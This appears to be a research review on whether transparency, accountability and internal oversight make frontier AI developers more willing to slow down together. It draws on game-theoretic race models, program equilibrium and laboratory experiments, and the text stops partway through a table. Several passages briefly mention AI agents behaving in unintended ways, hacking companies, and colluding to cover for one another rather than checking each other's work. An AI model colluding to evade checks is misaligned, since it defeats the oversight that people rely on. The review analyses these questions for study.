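# Restraint and cooperation among AI developers with differing governance and transparency

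## The question and what would answer it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They compete for customers, researchers, computer chips and investment, and several of their leaders believe the technology could do enormous harm. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of these companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They wrote that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Six weeks later,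 Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and within two days the heads of rival companies had publicly agreed.

So fierce competitors do sometimes hold back, or at least discuss doing so together. We don't yet know whether a company's governance affects which rivals it will hold back with. Some developers publish a good deal about their models, answer to outsiders who have some power over them, and employ people who can stop a project. Others do little of this. Perhaps developers of the first kind restrain competition more with each other than with the rest, much as democracies rarely go to war with one another. If so, better governance at one company would make it easier for its well-governed rivals to slow down too. If not, disclosure rules and independent boards may still be worth having, but they wouldn't slow a race in this way.

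Seven companies matter most here. Anthropic, in San Francisco, makes the Claude models. OpenAI, in the same city, makes ChatGPT and used to employ several of Anthropic's founders. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models and can draw on the profits of Google's search and advertising business. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also pays for its models largely out of advertising. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. In China, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Both Chinese companies have released many models with open weights, which anyone can download and run.

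### What the terms mean

Restraint means forgoing speed, a release or a capability gain that a developer could have had, for the sake of safety. OpenAI showed restraint in 2026 when it stopped training GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for a little more than two weeks after its AI agents had behaved in ways nobody intended, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

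Cooperation means developers acting together on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooling resources. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) describes a demanding version proposed by Musk, in which competitors would review one another's models before release. None of this requires companies to stop competing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies can agree not to undercut each other on safety and still compete on everything else.

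Transparency is how much outsiders can learn about a developer's models, safety practice and internal progress. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why it went ahead with them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcome these reports but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

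Accountability goes further than transparency: it is the power of people outside management to demand answers and impose consequences. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a written record makes a company answerable, but that accountability also requires that a bad answer can lead to correction or a penalty. For example, California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to report on catastrophic risk and lets the state's attorney general seek fines. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a case where accountability was missing. In mid-2024 OpenAI dissolved the team it had set up to work on controlling superhuman AI, senior safety researchers left, and the company did not have to justify itself to anyone. Legislators have since pressed harder, and in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety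 Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws called recent cases of AI agents hacking companies a warning shot.

Internal oversight covers the boards, committees, teams and procedures inside a company that can check or stop its projects. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff can report breaches anonymously, the board hears about such reports every quarter, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also ask who can stop a training run, rather than just recommend a delay, and whether anyone has used or tested that power. By this standard, a channel for reporting breaches is fairly weak oversight.

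"Well governed" is shorthand for a developer that is transparent, accountable and overseen from within. A developer can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, it can publish a great deal without being accountable to anyone.

Restraint can also be unilateral, holding whatever rivals do, or conditional, holding only if rivals do the same. Anthropic's policy contains both. The company promises to keep up its existing protections against users who want help with chemical or biological weapons, regardless of what competitors do. It also promises to delay a highly capable model until its own safety measures match those of its rivals, but only if it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Transparency affects restraint most directly here, because a rival that reveals nothing can never meet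 that condition, however careful it is in private.

### Why rivals race though both prefer safety

The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard model from game theory. In this case, two developers each choose to hold back or to race. Each cell in the table below gives developer A's payoff first and developer B's second. The numbers come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to set out the view of people who favour racing and then rejects that view.

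**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing its choice alone.

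Suppose that winning a reckless race is worth less than avoiding the race, because the winner has to live with what it built. Swapping the 3s and the 4s then gives an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

**Assurance game**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the assurance game, A does best to hold back if B holds back, and to race if B races. The game has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. Under the rule given by Askell and colleagues, a developer should hold back when doing so has the higher expected payoff, given the probability *p* that its rival will also hold back. Holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A holds back when *p* is above two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation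 would require *p* to be above 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

That is why information about a rival can solve the assurance game but not the prisoner's dilemma. If A learns that B is holding back, A does best in the assurance game by holding back too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same knowledge lets A get 4 by not holding back. A will hold back there only if the payoffs change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call changing the payoffs enforcement, and distinguish it from verification, which only provides information.

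Governance might do this through penalties that regulators, courts or a developer's own board impose whenever the developer races, though much depends on the size of the penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of between 1 and 2 for both sides creates an assurance game, in which each would hold back if it trusted the other to. If only A faces that penalty, B still races whatever A does, and A, knowing this, races as well. If A's penalty is above 2, A holds back whatever B does.

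Researchers disagree about which table fits real developers. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is an assurance game, since it would risk war, loss of control over the AI and the collapse of political checks at home. With its payoffs (10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each for mutual racing and 0 for being left behind), restraint is the better choice for a player who sees even slightly more than a one-in-nine chance that the other side will also show restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs fall on the border between the two games, with racing alone worth exactly as much as mutual restraint. They also warn that only the order of such numbers is meaningful, and nobody has measured an actual company's payoffs.

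A developer might not be in a dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both race earn more in each round than two who both play safe. Over the whole game, two safe players can expect 59 points each, and two racing players can expect 68 each before accounting for the risk of a disaster that wipes out their points. Mutual safety gives a higher expected score only if that risk is above about 13 percent. Executives who think the risk is below their own break-even point would rather race, and a rival's openness would give them no reason to stop.

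Companies interact repeatedly, and Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble an assurance game, because the threat of retaliation reduces the gain from racing. But a developer can retaliate only against a breach it has noticed. Transparency is therefore useful even in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, provided that the detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery, is short.

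### Three hypotheses

The joint-governance hypothesis is that two developers cooperate more when both are transparent, accountable and overseen. The reasoning follows the assurance game. Each developer's confidence in the other depends on how much the other reveals and how much the other would lose by breaking its word. An open developer paired with a closed one therefore gives assurance without receiving any.

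The similarity hypothesis holds that developers are more restrained towards each other when their governance is similar, whether or not it is good. Two secretive companies might understand each other's habits well enough to quietly reach an agreement, while an open company and a closed one might misread each other. The own-governance hypothesis holds that a well-governed developer is more restrained towards all its rivals, because its board or regulators would punish recklessness towards any of them.

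| Pair | Joint governance predicts | Similarity predicts | Own governance predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both well governed | Much restraint and cooperation | Much restraint and cooperation | Restraint by both |
| One of the two | Little | Little | Restraint by the well-governed developer only |
| Neither | Little | Much restraint and cooperation | Little |

All three hypotheses predict that two well-governed developers will cooperate, so finding such a pair does little to distinguish them. If two closed developers slowed down together, that would be evidence for the similarity hypothesis. The most useful case is a well-governed developer with both open and closed rivals. If it holds back with open rivals but races against closed ones, that favours the joint governance hypothesis, and if it treats them alike, that favours the own governance hypothesis. Both could also be partly true, with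 a company's own governance setting a base level of restraint and a well-governed rival adding to it.

### Why a test is hard

Six developers form only 15 pairs. If three of the six were well governed, there would be three pairs of well-governed developers, three pairs of poorly governed ones and nine mixed pairs. The pairs are also not independent. Each developer belongs to five of them, so one chief executive's change of mind can alter a third of the sample. A seventh developer would raise the count to 21 pairs, still far too few for statistics to settle much. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from formal models, laboratory experiments and the longer record of states and other industries.

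Developers with different governance also differ in other ways, most obviously in country. In a policy essay about the year 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. If Anthropic keeps its distance from DeepSeek, the Chinese political system may explain that better than DeepSeek's board or disclosures do. Size also matters, since a company with a huge advertising business can survive a delay that might ruin a start-up.

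Commercial position also matters. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race, and a leader may have selfish reasons to want everyone to slow down. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder between close front-runners, because each has more to gain from a small betrayal. In the two-country model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader, which leaves the leader much less time to respond to cheating. Two leading developers with similar governance, which is supposed to help them agree, might therefore still find agreement harder because their capabilities are also similar.

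Cooperation may also lead to transparency. When Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, and both promises were part of a joint move towards restraint. Gan starts from a proposed pause between the United States and China in which inspectors count chips and research becomes transparent, so there too the transparency would come with the agreement. Anyone who compared the parties afterwards without checking which came first would find transparent developers cooperating, and could wrongly conclude that transparency had led them to cooperate.

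The last difficulty is that outsiders can't see every case of restraint. Competition gives companies reasons to hide what their models can do, according to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), and a closed developer can shelve a dangerous model without leaving any public trace. Even if every company were equally restrained, the known cases would come mostly from the transparent ones. The strongest evidence would come from a developer whose governance changed while its country, size and market position stayed much the same, together with a record of how its rivals treated it before and after the change.

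## What formal models say about transparency and restraint

In an early model of an AI race, developers that know more about each other tend to take bigger risks, which is a reason to doubt that transparency leads to restraint. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

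A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. Applying the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams gives these risks of disaster:

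| | Nobody knows any capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enmity (*e* = 1), capability matters a lot (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder enmity (*e* = 0.5), capability matters less (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

An example shows why full knowledge can be so dangerous. If enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. The leader knows this, so it lowers its own safety until the runner-up has nothing to gain by overtaking. That level is the leader's lead divided by enmity, or 0.3, so the leader wins the race with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

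If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful because it expects to win anyway. Only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only when its rivals are weak too. When μ is high, this happens less often than two teams having similar capabilities, so private knowledge is safer than public knowledge. The second row of the table shows that this order can reverse. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as either, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead has less reason to cut safety when it might win without doing so.

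In that model, the side with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, since a weaker research programme sometimes succeeds first. Their parameter *m*, called decisiveness, sets how reliably the higher-scoring side wins. At *m* = 6, a side with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time, and a side with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 percent of the time. When they simulated two states with strong enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge for *m* below 6 and more dangerous for *m* above 6.

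Public knowledge of capabilities has two effects on a race. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind sees little point in taking risks. States that discover they are level cut corners to get ahead. The first effect is stronger when luck matters a lot, because cutting corners then helps little, and the second is stronger when small leads decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter more as the remaining steps become predictable, as happened in the race for the atomic bomb once physicists could estimate how much uranium it needed. If AI follows the same course, publishing capabilities would become riskier towards the end of the race.

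The paper illustrates both effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Better information might have prevented this buildup. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, set off another race by giving the Americans accurate information that the Soviets were ahead of expectations in space. These cases were chosen to show how the model works, so they don't test it.

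In both models, each side chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the other does, so knowing about a rival only helps it decide how hard to compete. Armstrong and colleagues leave agreements out of their model, but they concede in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreements.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds an agreement to the 2013 model. Every firm pledges a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, and the pledge takes effect only if all competitors sign. Losing is then less bad, because the winner keeps less. If firms pledge half of the profits and regard a donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, enmity falls by three eighths, and the leader that was 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.48 instead of 0.3. The paper also finds that firms rarely want to withdraw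 once they learn each other's capabilities, so the same information does less harm when an agreement has lowered the stakes.

### Pacing when each firm can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026 by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past development. Meanwhile, safety research raises the threshold of safe capability at a fixed speed *g*, which is faster than pausing but slower than racing.

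There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters happen, can rise with the distance above the threshold, but a constant hazard λ keeps the arithmetic simple.

Each firm's profit at any moment is exp(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* its rival's. α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how fast its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

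Suppose α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and the hazard is 0.8. If both firms pace, meaning they develop at speed *g* along the threshold, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with no risk of disaster. Pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 for each unit of current profit. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of 1 but they face the hazard of 0.8. Racing is worth only 1/(3 − 1 + 0.8) = 0.357 per unit, so both firms would rather pace.

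Whether they can do so depends on how much each firm loses by slowing down. When both slow from 1 to *g*, each gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth from its own progress but avoids a loss of (1 − *g*)β from its rival's. The net loss is (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. If the hazard is lower than that, racing is worth more than pacing. Either firm can get at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever the other does, so permanent pacing is impossible.

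A leader that slows down alone gives up the full (1 − *g*)α, which is 1 in the example, because its rival's progress still hurts it. If the hazard is above 1, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even alone, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard is between the two cutoffs, a firm does best to pace with a rival that paces and to race against one that always races.

| Hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
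|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

If the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. With *g* at 0.75, the cutoffs would be 0.25 and 0.5, and the hazard of 0.8 would be high enough to rule out racing.

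The middle region resembles the assurance game, in which each side holds back if it expects the other to. The firm that is ahead has to act on that expectation first, by slowing down while its rival catches up. Suppose the hazard is 0.8 and the firm is exactly at the safety threshold, with a lead of 0.1. It gets 0.370 if it slows and the rival then paces, 0.346 if it slows and the rival races on, and 0.357 if it never slows. It should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 46 percent likely to pace. If its lead is more than about 0.17, waiting takes too long, and it does better never to slow down. Close rivals find it easier to pace together in this model, whereas Askell and colleagues expected close front-runners to find cooperation harder.

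### How long a breach can stay hidden

So far, each firm has seen the other's progress immediately. Real developers have internal models that outsiders can't see, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag *L* between building a model and deploying it. Rivals see the model only when the firm deploys it. A firm can then promise to pace, race in secret and build up a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival finds out. The rival races in response but never closes the gap.

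The value of cheating in this way has two parts, the profits earned while the rival is still pacing and the profits earned after it has started to race. With the numbers above, the total is

B(*L*) = 0.4348 − 0.0776e^(−2.3*L*).

Pacing is worth 0.400 regardless of how long the rival takes to find out about cheating. Cheating is worth 0.357, the same as open racing, if the rival finds out immediately, and 0.4348 if the rival never finds out.

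| Lag *L* | Value of cheating | Can pacing last? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.357 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.373 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.386 | Yes |
| About 0.35 | 0.400 | Only just |
| 0.5 | 0.410 | No |
| 1 | 0.427 | No |

The longest lag at which pacing can last, *L**, is therefore about 0.35. At longer lags, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At a lag of 0.5, a firm gets 0.410 by cheating on a rival that paces, 0.400 if both pace, 0.357 if both race and 0.277 if its rival cheats on it.

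The longest lag at which pacing can last depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. It is only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, but 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing can last at any lag, and below 0.5 it can't last even with perfect information. Shortening the lag therefore helps only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who can follow a developer's internal research, could shorten the lag.

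Even a short lag doesn't guarantee restraint. Joint racing is also an equilibrium whenever there is any lag, so two firms that can see each other well may still race because each expects the other to. The model's numbers are only illustrative. Its time units have no calendar length, so a regulator can't use the 0.35 figure to work out how many months of secrecy would be too many.

### Stopping first or waiting for proof

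A little more transparency can also make things worse. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that race until they decide to stop, and can't restart once they have stopped. When one firm stops, the other finds out after a random delay. If firms find out slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. If they find out quickly, both firms stop in every equilibrium, on average only a little later than they would if they found out instantly.

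The model then adds the assumption that each firm fears its rival may be of a kind that never stops. Two willing firms could still stop on the same date, but each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Waiting for proof is more dangerous when news travels slowly, so faster news makes firms more tempted to wait.

In one example, a firm gives its rival only about an 8 percent chance of being willing to stop. Stopping on a common date can work if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 time units to arrive on average. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the average delay is below about 0.56, because a willing rival will then notice and follow quickly. Between these two values, the firms prefer to wait for proof, so neither stops and every equilibrium is a race to disaster.

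A pause based on trust alone could thus collapse when outsiders can see slightly better who is complying. Developers considering a joint slowdown therefore have reason to agree on good monitoring from the start, since improving it in small steps could take them through the levels of transparency that work worst. The example assumes that stopping is irreversible, though. A developer that could restart training would risk less by stopping first.

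### Strategies that read each other

Both models by Fudenberg and Koh rely on one firm observing what the other has already done. Other strategies depend on reading the other player's strategy in advance. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004 as program equilibrium. Each player submits a computer program, the programs read each other's code, and each program then chooses whether to cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that company bylaws or government constitutions could play the same role as code.

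The simplest such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's CliqueBot would then defect. But CliqueBot also defects against a cooperative program that differs from it by a single character.

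DupocBot is more flexible. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. It can therefore cooperate with many kinds of program, but not with one that defects against it. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof about the other, provided that each can search through long enough proofs. The proof they need exists because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under this theorem, a statement is provable if one can prove that it would be true if it were provable.

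These results depend on players being unable to change their behaviour without changing what the other side can read. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change their behaviour undetected, the only stable outcomes in pure strategies are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. They compare this to a test that covers only some situations, because a player can pass it and still behave differently in the others. A company's published safety policy has the same weakness if outsiders can't tell whether staff follow it.

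The paper also covers partial transparency, in which a program has only a rough idea of its opponent. It tests eight programs, including DupocBot and one that always defects, and varies how much each can learn about its opponent. Greater transparency raised both the most cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs spread through a simulated population. There were exceptions in narrow ranges at low transparency.

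Duclaux and colleagues regard this extra cooperation as a danger because they are concerned with AI agents that collude, covering for each other when they should be checking each other's work. The mathematics is the same whether the players agree to be careful or agree to cheat someone else. Companies that could read each other's commitments well enough to slow down together might also find it easier to keep prices high together.

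### Capability and conduct

The models' results on transparency differ largely because the models differ in what developers can learn about their rivals. In the 2013 model and its successor by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, developers learn how capable a rival is, which lets them judge how much they could gain by cutting corners. In the later models, they learn what a rival is doing or has committed to do, so they can judge whether it will return their restraint.

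To retaliate against a breach, players must also be able to act on what they learn. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that people in a laboratory based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done.

It is hard to check a developer's conduct without also revealing its capability. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm detects a breach by seeing that its rival is more capable than the agreement allows, so if the agreement then breaks down, both firms know exactly how close the race is. One possible solution is an inspector who sees a developer's internal models and tells rivals only whether it has kept within the agreed limit. That would suit developers that fear a close race but still want proof of restraint.

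Some agreements require developers' capabilities to be public. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard stays out of one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, so both sides have to know which of them is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues also accept that information plays a different role when agreements are possible, and that it can then leave everyone better off.

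### What the models imply for the three hypotheses

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* gives the joint-governance hypothesis its clearest support, but only if we infer that an opaque firm has a longer lag, because the model's two firms are alike and have the same lag. Suppose that both firms take equally long to deploy a model, but that rivals would notice a breach by the open firm after 0.1 time units and a breach by the closed firm after 0.5. In the worked example, pacing is worth 0.400 to both firms, while cheating is worth 0.373 to the open firm and 0.410 to the closed one. The closed firm would therefore cheat, and the open firm can predict this, so it has no reason to pace with a closed rival. Pacing could work between two open firms but not between two closed ones.

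This argument covers transparency but has little bearing on accountability or internal oversight. Accountability can be modeled as how much a developer stands to lose from a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, and show that races become safer as the players' average loss from a disaster rises. They also find that a democracy cuts safety more when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it reacts to the autocracy's corner-cutting. If courts and regulators make some developers lose much more from a disaster than others, the same reasoning implies that accountable developers will be most careful with each other. This matches the joint-governance pattern, and it doesn't require either side to see what the other is doing.

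Internal oversight could encourage restraint by helping rivals trust a developer. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm will stop first only if it has some confidence that its rival isn't the kind that never stops. A developer whose board has real power to stop a project is less likely to be that kind of rival. The model doesn't include a source for this confidence, so the link to oversight is also an inference.

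CliqueBot comes closest to supporting the similarity hypothesis, because it cooperates only with copies of itself. But it has to read the other program to recognise a copy. Two secretive companies with identical habits couldn't read each other this way, although the hypothesis was supposed to cover them too. DupocBot also shows that players don't need to be alike if each can prove what the other will do. Program equilibrium therefore fits joint governance better, provided that a company's published commitments actually control its behaviour.

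In the 2013 model, by contrast, two developers that are open about their capabilities run a higher risk of disaster than two that keep them private, when enmity is strong and capability matters a lot. If developers are considered well governed mainly because they publish how powerful their AI models are, two well-governed developers could be the most dangerous pair.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) supports the own-governance hypothesis with a model that has no rivalry between developers. It simulates users who decide whether to adopt an AI system and how often to check it, and developers who decide whether to make it safe. A developer that doesn't make its system safe saves the cost of safety but faces a penalty, and users who check will drop its product after one bad experience. Safe and widely used systems emerge when the penalty is larger than the cost of safety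 and checking is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. The pressure on the developer comes entirely from users and institutions, so it would be the same whichever rival the developer faced. But because the model leaves out rivalry, it can't show whether that pressure would still work in a race.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm can keep to the safe pace regardless of its rival's behaviour only when the hazard is above the upper cutoff. The length of the lag then stops mattering. The model's firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of society's losses. Liability for harm could therefore make a developer's restraint independent of what its rivals do. A change in its view of the danger could do the same, so executives who disagree about the hazard may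 behave differently even if their companies have the same governance.

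## Experiments with people and with language models

Many of the models above assume that a developer will hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. Experiments can test whether people behave this way, and whether their behavior depends on who their partner is or how much of the partner's choices they can see. The closest experiments don't divide players into well-governed and badly governed companies, so each can test only part of the three hypotheses.

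### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to play companies in a two-player technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were tied.

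Choosing Unsafe also put the winner's points at risk. The chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, at a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser did not face this risk, and one player's setback never hurt the other.

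The large prize makes even a small lead valuable. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 percent and the opponent always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once has a 90 percent chance of winning the whole prize and can expect about 99 points. The main deterrent is that the opponent may choose Unsafe in response, since each player can see the other's last choice, points, accumulated risk and position.

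Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions: that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. People chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice among six gambles before the race did not usefully predict how they played.

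The researchers then added the 10 percent condition, where people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The modest differences between the conditions may not be an effect of risk, because the groups played months apart and differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent condition and 23 percent in the 60 percent condition. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age and sex, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant.

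These comparisons are the experiment's closest test of the own-governance hypothesis. A higher maximum risk makes recklessness less rewarding whatever the opponent does, as a regulator's penalty might. Raising it from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference. A real penalty could still work better, because it needn't depend on luck and could also apply to the company that loses the race.

After their predictions were refuted, the researchers looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round on. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 83 percent higher after an Unsafe move by the opponent than after a Safe one (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). If such a player would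 choose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move, they would do so about 65 percent of the time after an Unsafe one.

This analysis was exploratory, meaning that the researchers chose it after seeing the results. A small *p*-value is then weaker evidence, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance. The coefficient was also smaller, at 0.28 (*p* = 0.057), in the regression that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be generally more reckless than others. The finding is still plausible, since people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas often copy their opponent's last move. But it needs to be confirmed with new players, and it doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

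The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent (*p* = 0.048), so players who were behind took more risks. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. A simpler regression that estimated a single effect of race position for all players showed no evidence that leaders were more careful.

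To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which players tend to adopt strategies that earn more than their own. Players can use four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move. Two players who open with Unsafe and then copy each other will race for the whole game, even though each would have played Safe after a Safe move by the other. Mutual racing therefore doesn't show that both sides would reject restraint.

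When players in the model respond strongly to earnings, the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10 percent is to always play Unsafe. At 60 percent it is the copier that opens with Unsafe, and at 90 percent it is the copier that opens with Safe. Real players did not switch in this way between 60 and 90 percent. The model came closest to their behaviour when earnings had little effect on which strategy players adopted. At the best-fitting setting, a player who meets someone with a strategy worth 10 points more adopts it with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)), or 52.5 percent, compared with 50 percent if earnings had no effect. The model can therefore describe the results, but its fit is poor evidence that people were responding to the incentives of the race.

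All players had the same full view of their opponents, and none had a board or a regulator, so the experiment can't test the joint-governance or similarity hypotheses. It gives some support to one step in the reasoning for joint governance, that people are more likely to return restraint when they can see it. The players were also individuals who could earn at most £5 on top of a £2 participation fee, while a chief executive who slows down must answer to investors and staff.

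### Language models and role-players as companies

Testing companies directly is impractical, so some researchers test people or language models instead. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares seven language models with people who had played the same race. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. The table gives the percentage of Unsafe choices for people and for five of the language models, along with the evolutionary model's predictions when players respond strongly to earnings.

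| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
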